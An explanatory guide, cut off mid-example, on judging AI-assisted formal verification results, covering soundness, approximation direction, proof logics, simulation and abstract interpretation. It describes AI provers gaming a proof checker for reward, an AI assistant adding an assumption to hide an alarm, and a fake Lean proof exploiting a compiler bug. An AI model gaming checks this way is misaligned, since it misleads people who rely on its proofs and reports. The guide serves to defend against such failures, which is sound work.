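# How to judge whether an AI-assisted proof tool's results can be trusted

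## What a verified claim says and what it rests on

Formal verification is a branch of computer science in which people prove mathematically that a program, a machine or a piece of reasoning has a stated property, and a computer checks the proof. Chip makers and builders of railway signalling have used it for decades, but because it is slow, they use it mostly where a fault could kill people or cost a great deal of money. Verifying software by hand takes experts years, according to Cade Metz in the New York Times. Several companies are now building AI systems that they hope will do it in hours or days. These systems write the proofs, and sometimes also the specifications and the checking programs around them, and users often see only the word "verified" as the result. That word is short for a longer claim about a mathematical description, and the claim applies to the real program or theorem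 only if many other conditions hold.

### The parts of a verification

The *system* is the real thing that a claim is about, such as an office lift with its motor, doors and controller code. A proof tool can't work on the physical lift, so an engineer writes a *model*, a mathematical description of the system that the tool can reason about. The lift's model might be a set of 60 states (ten floors, doors open or shut, cabin rising, sinking or still) together with the rules for getting from one state to the next. The *specification* is the formal statement to prove, with its assumptions. For the lift, it could be "the doors are never open while the cabin moves", assuming that the door sensor works. A *verifier* is a program that reports whether a model meets a specification. For a model this small, a very simple verifier is enough. It starts with the cabin at rest on the ground floor and follows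 every rule until it finds no new states.

Most models are far too big for that. One alternative is a *solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints, or for a proof that there are none. A program that completes sudoku puzzles is a small example. The lift engineer asks a solver for a run that ends with the doors open and the cabin moving, and hopes that no such run exists. Another alternative is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks a proof written by a person or an AI system. A student proving that two even numbers have an even sum types in the argument, and the assistant marks any line that does not follow. Much of the recent AI work uses Lean, a proof assistant and programming language that began at Microsoft in the early 2010s.

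A proof assistant's *kernel* is the small part that checks every inference. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the programs that help build a proof can be as complex as needed, because they end by producing an explicit proof object, which the kernel checks. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, which describes a small prover, gives the same rule as its "first law". The prover may report success only if an independent check returns "true" for the complete proof and the user's original goal, so a bug in the search can waste time but cannot produce a false theorem.

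A *certificate* is a record of a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For example, a filled-in sudoku grid is a certificate that the puzzle has a solution. The solution may take an hour to find but only a minute to check. Lean's proof objects can serve as certificates because users can export them and run them through Nanoda, an independently developed checker written in Rust.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a reported proof to establish the stated result. It need not include the person or AI tool that found the proof. For a mathematical theorem in Lean, the trusted base can be as small as the source code of one checker. Running verified Lean code as an ordinary program adds the compiler, the code generator and the runtime (the supporting C++ code that manages memory while a program runs). Even proof checkers verified down to machine code leave something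 to trust. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* describes such checkers, and their trusted base still includes the definitions of the input format and the logic, a model of the processor and its memory, and the HOL4 theorem prover and the computer it runs on.

### Soundness, completeness and the answer "unknown"

A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true of the model. It is *complete* if it can prove everything that is true of the model. With M for the model and P for the specification:

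- Soundness: if the verifier reports "proved" for M and P, then M satisfies P.
- Completeness: if M satisfies P, then the verifier can report "proved" for M and P.

Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that never reports "proved" is sound and one that always does is complete. Soundness matters much more to someone relying on a "proved" result, because an unsound tool can report a false claim as proved, while an incomplete tool only leaves some true claims unproved.

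Readers should take care with the word "sound" in a tool's documentation because, as Yannis Smaragdakis (2016) points out, people use it in two opposite ways. For an analysis that inspects code without running it, "sound" typically means that the tool catches all bugs. For an analysis that watches the program run, it typically means that every warning is a true bug. Smaragdakis's own definition, given in lecture slides, is "analysis claim implies truth", which covers both uses but requires the reader to find out what is claimed for the tool. In Communications of the ACM, Bertrand Meyer defines soundness as rejecting all violations and completeness as accepting everything desirable, and observes that neither term means anything until somebody has chosen the property. Termination, for example, is desirable in a program that computes a payslip but a violation in one that runs a lift.

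Nobody can build a general verifier that is sound, complete and certain to finish. This follows from Rice's theorem, which lecture notes from Brown University prove as follows. Suppose a program R could decide whether any given program has a property P, where P depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't. Assume that a program which runs forever without output lacks P (if it has P, use the opposite property instead). Take a program F that has P. For any program D, build a new program that runs D, discards the result, and then runs F. If D halts, the new program computes exactly what F computes, so it has P. If D runs forever, so does the new program, and it lacks P. Running R on the new program would therefore show whether D halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every D, so R cannot exist.

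*Static Program Analysis*, by Møller and Schwartzbach, concludes that automated reasoning about software must in general approximate. This limit applies even when the tool only has to check a statement supplied by a person or an AI system. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves a version of Rice's theorem both for tools that discover true statements about a program and for tools that check statements they receive.

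A sound tool that has to stop at some point therefore needs a third answer besides "proved" and "refuted". It may print "unknown", or "might fail", or simply run out of time. None of these is evidence that the system is faulty, and none is evidence that it is safe. (What an approximate tool's "proved" and "error found" are worth depends on whether it over-approximates, by including behaviour that the system lacks, or under-approximates, by leaving some out.)

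There are ways around the theorem in particular cases. The 60-state lift has a finite model, so a verifier can check all of it. With a proof assistant, a person or an AI system has to find the proof, and may fail, while the kernel has the much easier job of checking it. This division of labour is the main reason AI systems and proof assistants work so well together.

### The claim in full

Written out, a verified claim has this form:

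> Under assumptions A, model M satisfies specification P, according to checker K, version V.

One case shows how much the single word leaves out. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from the same year, includes one of the main theorems, which fits the form as follows.

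| Part | lean-zip |
|---|---|
| A, assumptions | The data are smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gigabyte, in round terms) |
| M, model | The functions for compressing and decompressing, as Lean's logic defines them |
| P, specification | Decompressing the compressed data returns the original data, at every compression level |
| K, checker | Lean's kernel |
| V, version | The Lean release with which the user builds the project |

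The blogger then removed the theorems and documentation from the code and had a Claude agent fuzz what remained, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. After about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory error in the verified application code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's archive-header reader, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of contents made the program request that much memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To reserve space for n bytes, the runtime added 24 to n, and for the largest possible n the sum wrapped round to about 23, so the program got a tiny buffer and could write far past its end. Neither bug made the theorem false, because the theorem was about M, which included neither the header reader nor the C++ runtime.

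Assumptions deserve the same attention as the specification, because they can be hidden in the proof as well as in the statement. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits showed a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove the theorem, whereas Anthropic's genuine formalisation takes 13 million. Lean even displayed the blue check marks it puts beside a proved result. The short "proof" used a function that cuts a piece out of a string. For an extremely large starting position, Lean's logical definition of the function gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. The "proof" combined these results to conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction. The kernel made no mistake, but the proof relied on an extra, false axiom that the compiled code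 had computed the right answer. Lean lists a proof's axioms on request, and in the full form this one belongs under A, where a reader could have seen it.

The version number matters for a similar reason. The string bug affected every stable release of Lean up to 4.33.1. A worse bug, fixed in release 4.32.2 on 28 July (Lean, 2026), was in the kernel itself. Hostile code could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Without a version number, "checked in Lean" could refer to a release with either bug.

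### Three links from checker to intention

The user cares about the system and about what they wanted from it, and the full claim mentions neither. Three further steps lead there:

1. K accepts the proof, so M satisfies P. This holds if K is sound and the rest of its trusted base is correct.
2. M covers the system, so the system satisfies P. For a specification that forbids something, "covers" means that everything the system can do appears among the behaviours of M. The assumptions A must also hold where the system operates.
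3. P expresses what the user meant, so the system does what the user wanted.

Each can fail while the others hold, as the lift shows:

- The model matches the lift and the rule about the doors is the right one, but the checker mishandles negative floor numbers and accepts a proof although, in the model, the doors can open between the basement and the ground floor.
- The checker is sound and the rule is right, but in the model the door sensor reports at once, whereas the sensor in the building reports half a second late and the cabin sets off with its doors open.
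- The checker is sound and the model is exact, but a lift whose doors never open at all also obeys the rule, and that is the lift the builder has installed.

The third failure is easy to reproduce with lean-zip's theorem, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem. The project also has proofs about the compression format itself, and a user who wants smaller files needs to look at those too.

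The same links apply in mathematics, with the intended theorem in place of the system. The second link is whether Lean's definition of, say, a prime number or an elliptic curve is the one mathematicians use, and the third is whether the formal statement built from those definitions is the theorem they intended.

Considering each link separately helps readers assess strong claims. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes work on production cryptographic code for the Ethereum Foundation. Extraction tools translate the Rust code into Lean, libraries supply the specifications, two commercial AI provers write the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them, "so AI output cannot compromise soundness". That claim is fair for the first link if the kernel has no defects (the paper dates from May, two months before the July repair). The second link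 depends on the extraction tools, which the kernel cannot check. According to the Lean project, any assumptions such a tool makes about how its output relates to the original program become part of the trusted base. The third link depends on the specification libraries and on whoever chose the theorems.

### What AI assistance changes

If the kernel is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. The number of failed attempts before the accepted proof doesn't affect its validity.

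People used to examine a proof closely as well as check it. Somebody who spent two years on a proof by hand had many chances to notice that the specification was too weak or the model missed a case, and colleagues who read the result might notice too. Their reading informally tested all three links at once, but it isn't possible at the present scale. The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 has about 17 million lines, which is too many for any human to digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. People can still read the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which are usually much shorter, and should now put most of their effort there.

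Training adds a second difficulty. AI systems learn to write Lean through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which success earns a reward. If success means that the checker accepted the proof, a trick that gets past the checker earns the same reward as a valid proof. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says of AI systems with a goal that "they will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal". He is speaking generally and gives no figures for proof checkers. There is firmer evidence that models can find the defects. With help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin found the kernel bug that Lean (2026) fixed on 22 July, and Trail of Bits found the string bug while trying out GPT-5.6 on code review. People directed the work and reported the bugs in both cases, so neither shows a model exploiting a checker on its own initiative, but it would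 be unwise to wait for such a case before taking precautions. Lean's reference manual already classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", alongside code written to deceive, and recommends stricter checks for them than for an honest colleague's work.

Once the full claim is written down, the assessor finds out in which direction the tool approximates, because that determines what "proved" can mean. The assessor then tests the second link, first by asking whether a proof about the model holds for the running system and then by looking for behaviour that the model omits. Next, the assessor tests the third link, whether the proved statement is the intended one. The assessor then lists what the AI component produced (proof, invariant, specification, perhaps the checker), identifies what checks each item, and runs the proof again, with independent checkers if it comes from a proof assistant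 or through a certificate if it is a solver's verdict. The findings go into an assurance argument, a structured case that ties the claim to its evidence and includes the remaining doubts.

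## Find out whether the tool over-approximates or under-approximates

An assessor has to find out whether the tool reasoned about everything the program can do and possibly more (an over-approximation) or only about things the program really does, possibly not all of them (an under-approximation). Only an over-approximation can prove that a fault never occurs, and only an under-approximation can prove that one does. (An exact description counts as both.)

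### What each result proves

A *state* is a snapshot of a program, with the value of every variable at one moment. Let R be the set of states that the program can reach, and B the set of bad states, which the specification forbids. The program is safe if R and B have no state in common. A tool usually can't compute R, so it works with a larger set O that includes all of R, or with a smaller set U that lies wholly inside R. It then compares that set with B:

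| Result | What follows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| O and B share no state | The program is safe | Every state in R is also in O, so none of them is bad |
| O and B share a state | Nothing yet | The shared state may lie outside R, which makes it a false alarm |
| U and B share a state | The program has a real error | Every state in U is also in R, so the program can reach the bad state |
| U and B share no state | Nothing yet | The program may reach a bad state that U leaves out |

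Both kinds of tool can report "no errors found." A tool that over-approximates has then proved safety, while one that under-approximates has only searched for errors without finding any.

Suppose a loop counts i upwards from 0 in steps of 2 and stops after 8, so that i takes the values 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. An *interval analysis* keeps only the smallest and largest value of each variable. For i it keeps [0, 8], which also includes 1, 3, 5 and 7. That is cheap, since two numbers are enough however long the loop runs. The loop contains three divisions, and the tool checks whether any divisor can be zero:

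| Divisor | Range in the tool | Tool's report | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| i − 9 | [−9, −1] | Proved safe | Safe |
| i − 3 | [−3, 5] | Possible division by zero | False alarm, because i is never 3 |
| i | [0, 8] | Possible division by zero | Real error when i is 0 |

The two warnings look the same, so the user has to do more work to find out which one is real. A bug finder that tries only some of the values can instead miss a real error. It finds the error if it tries 0 and 2 but misses it if it tries 2 and 4, although {0, 2} and {2, 4} are equally valid under-approximations. It never raises the false alarm about i − 3, because i is never 3. Ascari, Bruni and Gori (2024) make the same points with a similar loop in *Limits and Difficulties in the Design of Under-Approximation Abstract Domains*.

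Even a well-built tool can raise false alarms. *A Correctness and Incorrectness Program Logic* (Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2015 theorem about abstractions that discard some information but not all of it. For every such abstraction, there is a program on which any sound analysis using it raises at least one false alarm. Anyone who sells a tool as sound, automatic and free of false alarms should therefore say for which programs.

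Intervals work badly for a bug finder, which under-approximates. After the instruction "set x to 5", an over-approximation may keep any set that includes 5, but the only useful under-approximation is the set {5} itself. If the tool's notation can't express that set, the tool must use the empty set, which gives no information. Ascari and colleagues prove that under-approximating notations of reasonable size have this problem with operations as common as repeated addition. Bug finders therefore mostly run the program or follow selected paths through it.

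### Hoare triples and incorrectness triples

Each direction has a logic of its own. In 1969 Tony Hoare introduced what people now call a *Hoare triple*, written {P} c {Q}. It means that if program c starts in a state that satisfies P, and finishes, then it finishes in a state that satisfies Q. In 2020 Peter O'Hearn, then at Facebook and University College London, published a logic for proving that bugs exist. His *incorrectness triple*, written [P] c [Q], means that c can reach every state that satisfies Q from some starting state that satisfies P. With post(c, P) for the set of all states in which c can finish after starting in P, the definitions are mirror images:

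- {P} c {Q} holds if post(c, P) ⊆ Q.
- [P] c [Q] holds if Q ⊆ post(c, P).

Hoare's Q is thus an O, and O'Hearn's Q is a U. Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, a set of lecture slides, compare the two on a program that sets y to 42 if x is even and otherwise does nothing:

| Start (P) | End (Q) | Hoare triple | Incorrectness triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | y = 42 and x is even | False: if x is odd, y stays 0 | True |
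| y = 0 and x is even | y = 42 | True | False: Q includes x = 1, y = 42, which the program cannot reach |

Both logics have a *consequence rule*, which lets a user adapt a triple after proving it, but the two rules allow opposite changes. A Hoare triple stays true if P becomes narrower or Q becomes wider. For example, if a program always finishes with y below 10, it also always finishes with y below 100. An incorrectness triple instead stays true if P becomes wider or Q becomes narrower. For example, if a program can produce every value of y from 1 to 10, it can produce 7.

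O'Hearn summed up the practical effect, which is large, on a slide that Bruni and Gori reproduce. A proof of correctness has to cover every path through the program, though it may leave out details along a path. To prove that a bug exists, those details have to be kept, but whole paths may be skipped, which saves a great deal of time. The slides, which include the motto "do not spam the developers!", describe a company where programmers submit over 100,000 changes a week and a tool should report errors within 15 minutes.

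It also explains why "sound" has the two opposite uses that Smaragdakis pointed out. A prover that skips half the paths is unsound because it may report a faulty program as safe, but a bug finder that skips them is still sound as a bug finder because every error it reports is real. In both logics, soundness alone is easy to achieve, because {P} c {true} and [P] c [false] hold for every program but give no information about it.

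O'Hearn's principle of denial connects the two logics. Suppose someone has proved {P} c {Q}, and a bug finder then shows that c, started in a state that satisfies P, can finish in a state that does not satisfy Q. The Hoare triple must be false, so something in the proof, the checker or the model is wrong. One genuine counterexample that satisfies the assumptions is enough to refute a "verified" claim.

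Neither logic can fully replace the other. *Outcome Logic* (2023) gives the example of a small C program that requests memory and writes to it without checking that the request succeeded. A Hoare triple can list "the write worked" and "the address was null" as possible outcomes, but it would also hold if the request never failed, so it does not prove the bug, whereas an incorrectness triple can. The paper offers a single framework for both kinds of reasoning.

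Conversely, an incorrectness triple cannot show that an alarm is false. *Calculational Design of [In]Correctness Transformational Program Logics by Abstract Interpretation* (2023) uses a factorial program that never finishes if its input is negative. For negative inputs, an alarm about the code that follows is false because that code never runs. A Hoare triple proves this with "false" as its Q, but incorrectness logic cannot express it.

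### Finding the inputs and settling alarms

An incorrectness triple guarantees that an error is reachable, but it may not identify the inputs that cause it. Ascari, Bruni and colleagues (2023), in *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic*, show this with a program that sets z to 42 if x is even and y is odd, where z = 42 counts as the error. The incorrectness triple

[z = 11] c [z = 42, x is even, y is odd]

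is true, yet starting with z = 11, x = 0 and y = 0 produces no error. In *sufficient incorrectness logic*, a triple ⟨P⟩ c ⟨Q⟩ means that every starting state in P has at least one run that ends in Q. Here P has to be something like "x is even and y is odd", which a programmer can turn straight into a test.

The words "at least one run" matter when a program makes random choices or depends on timing, because the test may pass several times before it fails, so a pass does not refute the report. If the triple holds with P as "true", the error can occur from any starting state. Ascari, Bruni and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Sources of (Memory) Errors via Backward Analysis*, call such errors "manifest" and expect programmers to be more willing to fix them.

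Bruni and colleagues developed *local completeness logic*, which can establish correctness as well as real errors. As in O'Hearn's logic, the set Q lies inside post(c, P), but the tool must also represent Q and post(c, P) identically. For an interval analysis, this means they have the same smallest and largest values.

In one of their examples, x starts at 1 or 999. A loop repeatedly subtracts 1 (if x is above 0) or adds 1 (if x is below 1000), and it may stop at any time. The program can therefore reach every whole number from 0 to 1000, but the proof needs only Q = {0, 2, 1000}. That is enough to settle quite different specifications:

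- "x is at most 1000" holds. The smallest and largest values in Q are 0 and 1000, and the program's real values have the same limits.
- "x is at least 100" fails. Q includes 0 and 2, and the program really reaches both.

For "x is never 500", the same Q gives no answer. Q does not include 500, although the program can reach it. A verdict is guaranteed only if the tool's notation can express the specification exactly, and no single interval consists of every number except 500. A proof also requires that no step of the program loses precision that matters for the inputs in question. When a step does, Bruni and colleagues suggest using it as a guide to a finer abstraction.

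### Tests, bounded checks and completeness thresholds

Testing is the most familiar under-approximation. *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* groups it with symbolic bug finding, in which a tool follows a path through the program with symbols in place of specific inputs and uses a solver to find inputs that lead down that path. The fuzzing of lean-zip was also an under-approximation, so it could find real bugs but could not show that no others exist.

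*Bounded model checking* looks more like a proof. The tool translates all runs up to some length into one large formula and uses a solver to check whether any of them reaches a bad state. Unlike a test, this covers every input at once. But it misses any error beyond the bound, even one that occurs on every run. *U-Turn* (Ascari, Bruni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that sets x to 10, subtracts 1 until x is 0, and then fails. Every run fails, but an analysis that follows the loop only twice never reaches the failure. The paper's remedy is to run O'Hearn's logic forwards until it finds the error, then work backwards to the inputs with sufficient incorrectness logic, following the loop the same number of times.

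A bounded check becomes a full proof if the bound is large enough. A *completeness threshold* is a number k such that if no run of up to k steps violates the property, no run of any length does. Kroening and Strichman introduced the idea, according to *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024).

The 60-state lift has an obvious threshold of 59 steps. The shortest route to a state never visits any state twice, so it takes at most 59 steps, and checking all runs of that length or shorter covers every state the lift can reach. The same reasoning is much less helpful for a chip with 100 one-bit registers, which may have 2^100 states. The chip's true threshold may be far smaller, but somebody has to prove that.

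The data in ordinary programs can grow without limit, and the thresholds known for finite models do not carry over. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs* (2023) looks at programs that work through an array. For these programs, a proof for arrays of up to ten cells is easy to automate, but a proof for all sizes usually takes tedious manual work.

Checking a program at one small size is sometimes enough to prove it safe at every size. For example, suppose a loop runs i from 0 to s − 1 over an array with s cells, numbered from 0, and reads cell i + k for some fixed k. If k is 0, the loop is safe at every size. If k is anything else, the loop reads outside the array even when s = 1, so passing a check at s = 1 proves the general case. But if the program also had a line that read one cell too far only when s is 11, it would pass a check of all sizes up to ten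 and still be unsafe.

People tend to assume that small cases are typical. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) warns that, without a formal guarantee that this is true, bounded proofs can give "a false sense of correctness". *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* provides the guarantee for certain programs that traverse arrays without changing the memory layout. It also mentions a related idea, called a *cutoff*, for networks of identical processes. If the network works at every size up to the cutoff, it works at every size.

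When a loop has a natural limit, a simpler option is to use a bounded checker that can separately verify that no run repeats the loop more times than the bound allows. If that check also passes, the bound has excluded no runs. An assessor who receives a bounded result should ask for the bound and either this check or a proof of the threshold.

### Removing false alarms by refinement

With an over-approximating tool, the usual problem is the alarm that may or may not be real. *Counterexample-guided refinement* is a standard way to sort this out automatically:

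1. The tool checks the over-approximation. If it contains no bad state, the program is safe and the work is done.
2. Otherwise the tool takes a path that leads to a bad state and tries to follow it in the program itself, often with a solver. If the program can take that path, the error is real.
3. If it can't, the tool finds the step where the path breaks down, adds a fact to the abstraction that rules the step out, and starts again.

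Bruni and colleagues give an example of over-approximation. A program starts with x = 11 and adds 10 any number of times while x is below 1000. Then, if x is exactly 30, it sets x to −1, which the specification forbids. x only takes the values 11, 21, 31 and so on, so the program is safe. But a tool that records only whether x is positive, negative or zero can't rule out 30, so it raises a false alarm.

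Bruni and colleagues propose adding the fact "x is not 30" to the abstraction. The loop doesn't preserve this fact on its own, because the abstraction still includes 20, which is positive and not 30, and one more pass turns 20 into 30. Adding "x is not 20" leaves the same problem with 10, which leads to 20. Adding "x is not 10" solves it, because only 0 leads to 10, and 0 is not positive. All these facts hold at the start and every pass preserves them, so together they form an invariant, and the tool can report a proof. If x had started at 10, the tool could have followed the path 10, 20, 30, −1 in the real program and reported a real error.

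Refinement can keep adding small facts forever, in which case the tool has to stop and report "unknown". A better fact often prevents this. In this example, "the last digit of x is 1" can replace all three. A person or an AI system may suggest the fact, and a wrong suggestion only wastes time, provided that the tool itself checks that the fact holds at the start and that every pass preserves it.

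### Inputs, environment and bad states

Adding an assumption also makes alarms disappear. This is quicker than refinement but much riskier, because refinement only removes states from O that the program can't reach, while an assumption removes whatever its author chose to exclude, which can include states the program does reach.

Suppose a program reads a number n, counts i from 0 to n in steps of 2, and divides by i − 10. The tool raises an alarm, and an AI assistant adds the assumption that n is at most 8. The range of i is now [0, 8], the divisor lies between −10 and −2, and the tool reports "proved". Then a user types 12, i reaches 10, and the program crashes. The tool's result is correct under that assumption, and its interval for i still includes more values than i takes when n is at most 8. But the model now leaves out some inputs that people really type, which makes it an under-approximation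 of the program's actual use, so the full claim has to list the assumption under A.

The direction therefore has to be right for each part of the model separately. For a safety proof, extra inputs or extra behaviour in the environment can only add reachable states, and extra bad states can only make the proof harder, so it is safe to include too much of any of them. An error report needs the reverse:

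| Part of the model | For a safety proof | For an error report |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every input that can occur, or more | Only inputs that can occur |
| Environment | Every reply that sensors, users and other programs can give, or more | Only replies that they can give |
| Bad states | Every state that counts as a failure, or more | Only states that count as failures |

If even one part is wrong for a safety proof, the proof no longer applies to the real system. For its own treatment of the program, a toolmaker can often supply a general proof that O includes R, by means of what mathematicians call a simulation or a Galois connection. No such theorem stands behind an assumption about users or sensors, so someone has to compare it with the real world. (Rounding can also cause trouble, since an interval that a tool calculates with exact arithmetic may leave out values that the running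 program produces.)

The safe direction of approximation reverses when the specification lists allowed behavior instead of forbidden behavior. Engineers who define a safe zone for a robot arm should draw it slightly too small, because everything outside the zone then counts as a bad state, including some states that are actually safe.

Some tools both over-approximate and under-approximate, so either "proved" or "error found" can be wrong. For example, a tool might follow the loop from the first example only twice and also keep intervals. It would reach i = 0 and i = 2 and store [0, 2]. It would then raise a false alarm for a division by i − 1, since i is never 1, and miss the error in a division by i − 4, since the real program divides by zero when i is 4. Such a tool may still be useful for finding things worth looking at, but each alarm needs confirming, and a report with no alarms doesn't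 prove that the program has no errors.

### Questions for the tool's documentation

Toolmakers sometimes leave program behaviour out of the analysis on purpose, because false alarms frustrate programmers and some language features are very hard to analyse. One such feature is *reflection*, where a running program looks up functions by name and calls them. A toolmaker may ignore reflection, or assume that two pointers never refer to the same memory, to make the tool faster and reduce warnings. Pulse, a bug finder from Facebook, can drop some paths through a program, which Ascari and colleagues describe as a key feature. These choices are sensible for a bug finder, but a user who takes a lack of warnings as a proof will be misled.

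The documentation, or failing that the developers, should be able to answer these questions:

- Does "sound" mean that the tool misses no errors, or that every error it reports is real? Is there a theorem, and on what assumptions?
- Does the tool limit loop passes, recursion depth or the size of the data? When it hits a limit, does it print "unknown", or does it print the same message as for a full proof?
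- What happens when time runs out on one path or one function? If the tool skips it and carries on, the final "no errors" applies only to the rest.
- How does the tool treat a library function whose code it doesn't have? Allowing any result at all is safe for a proof, while assuming that the call does nothing is not.
- Which language features does the tool ignore on purpose? Reflection, concurrency, arithmetic overflow and code in other languages are worth asking about by name.
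- Which assumptions does the tool add by default, and does it list them with the result?
- Does the tool hide or filter warnings that it rates as unlikely? In an over-approximating tool, every hidden warning is a possible error that nobody has ruled out.
- Does an error report come with an input that reproduces the error? If so, the user can run it.
- Which settings change the answers to any of the above, and which settings produced this result?

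The same program may work as a prover with one option and as a bug finder with another, and an AI agent that chooses its own options may pick whichever finishes first. The assessor should therefore ask for the exact command as well as the verdict. If nobody can say whether the tool over-approximated or under-approximated, the assessor should treat "proved" as "found no errors" and "error found" as a warning to investigate.

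## Check that a proof about the model holds for the system

A proof about a model applies to the real system only if the model covers everything the system can do. *Transfer* is the step from "the model has the property" to "the system has the property". Engineers usually justify this step with a *simulation*, which here means a relation between the system's states and the model's states, not a program that imitates something.

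### Matching every step

Write s ~ m when the model state m represents the system state s. For the office lift, s might include the cabin's height in millimetres and m only the nearest floor. The relation ~ is a simulation if it meets three conditions:

1. **Start.** For every state s in which the system can start, the model has a starting state m with s ~ m.
2. **Step.** If s ~ m and the system can go from s to s′, then the model can go from m to some m′ with s′ ~ m′.
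3. **Bad states.** If s ~ m and s is bad, then m is bad.

The third condition is enough for safety. *Simulation Preorder* (Katoen, 2007), a set of lecture slides, gives the stricter textbook definition, which requires related states to agree on every basic fact the specification can mention.

The transfer theorem for safety is that if ~ is a simulation and the model never reaches a bad state, the system never reaches one either. To prove it, take any run of the system, s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Condition 1 gives a model starting state m₀ with s₀ ~ m₀. Condition 2 gives a model step from m₀ to some m₁ with s₁ ~ m₁, then a step from m₁ to some m₂ with s₂ ~ m₂, and so on up to mₙ. If sₙ were bad, mₙ would be bad too, by condition 3. But the model can reach mₙ and never reaches a bad state, so sₙ is not bad.

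The lift with the slow door sensor fails condition 2, because the real cabin can set off with its doors open and the model has no matching step. An engineer who tries to prove condition 2 will get stuck at this step and learn what to add to the model. Once the engineer adds it, the proof about the doors fails, as it should.

Some tools build the model and the relation together. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, describe a compiler that does this from a program's text. The user chooses what to keep of each variable, and the compiler builds a model with a step to match each step the program can take. The model may also have other steps, so it over-approximates the program. Checking a full 16-bit multiplier directly had proved impractical, so they kept only the remainders of most of the numbers after division by one small number at a time. The remainder of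 a product depends only on the remainders of its factors, and the remainders for several well-chosen divisors together determine the product.

Simulations can also form a chain. If model B covers system A, and model C covers B, then C covers A, because each step of A has a matching step in B, which in turn has a matching step in C. A long transfer can therefore consist of several short ones, each with its own proof.

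### Sound operations make a sound analysis

An interval analysis works with whole sets of states instead of single ones. Patrick and Radhia Cousot's theory of *abstract interpretation*, from 1977, gives conditions for transfer in this case. It uses two maps:

- The *abstraction* α turns a set of values into the tool's most precise description of it. For intervals, α({0, 2, 4, 6, 8}) = [0, 8].
- The *concretisation* γ turns a description into the set of all values it allows. For whole numbers, γ([0, 8]) = {0, 1, 2, …, 8}.

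Write a ⊑ b if description a is at least as precise as b, which for intervals means that a lies inside b. The two maps form a *Galois connection* if, for every set X and every description a,

α(X) ⊑ a exactly when X ⊆ γ(a).

Putting α(X) in place of a gives X ⊆ γ(α(X)). Going to the description and back may therefore add values but never loses one.

For each operation f in the program, the tool has its own version f♯, which works on descriptions. The version f♯ is sound if, for every description a,

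f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)).

The new description must allow every result of applying f to a value that the old description allows. Ascari and colleagues illustrate this with the absolute value, which removes a minus sign. A tool may turn [n, m] into [0, max(|n|, |m|)]. This is sound but imprecise, because it turns [1, 1] into [0, 1], while the most precise sound version leaves [1, 1] unchanged. A careless programmer might take the absolute values of the two ends and put them in order. This version turns [−3, 2] into [2, 3], which leaves out the possible results 0 and 1. If the program then divides by the result, the tool will report "proved safe" for a division that can fail.

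If every operation is sound, so is the whole analysis. When the program performs f and then g, the values after f lie in the description that f♯ produces, so the values after g lie in the one that g♯ produces from it. Where two branches meet, the tool takes a description that covers both. Loops need a slightly longer argument, since nobody knows in advance how many times they will run:

1. Let F(X) be the set of starting states together with every state that one pass of the loop can produce from a state in X. The set of reachable states is the smallest X for which F(X) ⊆ X.
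2. The tool looks for a description a with F♯(a) ⊑ a, so that one more pass adds nothing new.
3. Since F♯ is sound, F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)) ⊆ γ(a). So γ(a) is one of the sets in line 1, and the smallest such set, which contains all the reachable states, lies inside it.

Cousot and Cousot (2002), in *On Abstraction in Software Verification*, prove a general version in a few lines. Toolmakers like the result because they can prove each operation sound once and then analyse any number of programs. But a single unsound operation can spoil the analysis of every program that uses it.

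Hand-made models have no such general proof. Cousot and Cousot observe that people often write the model by hand without discussing whether it is correct. They add that, for questions about which states a program can reach, finding a good enough model is logically equivalent to finding an invariant, and proving the model sound is equivalent to proving that every step preserves the invariant. A hand-made model therefore saves a lot of work only if nobody proves it correct, so a short proof about the model may leave out the difficult part.

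### A controller worked by hand

Suppose a heating controller adjusts a room once a minute, and x is the number of degrees by which the room is too warm (or too cold, if x is negative). Each minute the controller halves the error, while sunshine, open windows and so on add a disturbance w:

x becomes 0.5x + w.

At the start |x| is at most 1, and |w| is never more than 1. The specification is that |x| never exceeds 2.5.

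An interval analysis calculates a bound for each minute. If |x| is at most b now, then a minute later it is at most 0.5b + 1. Starting from 1, the bounds are

1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375, …

After k minutes the bound is 2 − (1/2)^k, which gets ever closer to 2 but never reaches it. With exact arithmetic, a tool that only repeated this calculation would run forever. Many tools therefore use *widening*, which means jumping ahead to a larger description and checking whether one more pass stays inside it. Here a jump to 2 works:

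- At the start, |x| ≤ 1 ≤ 2.
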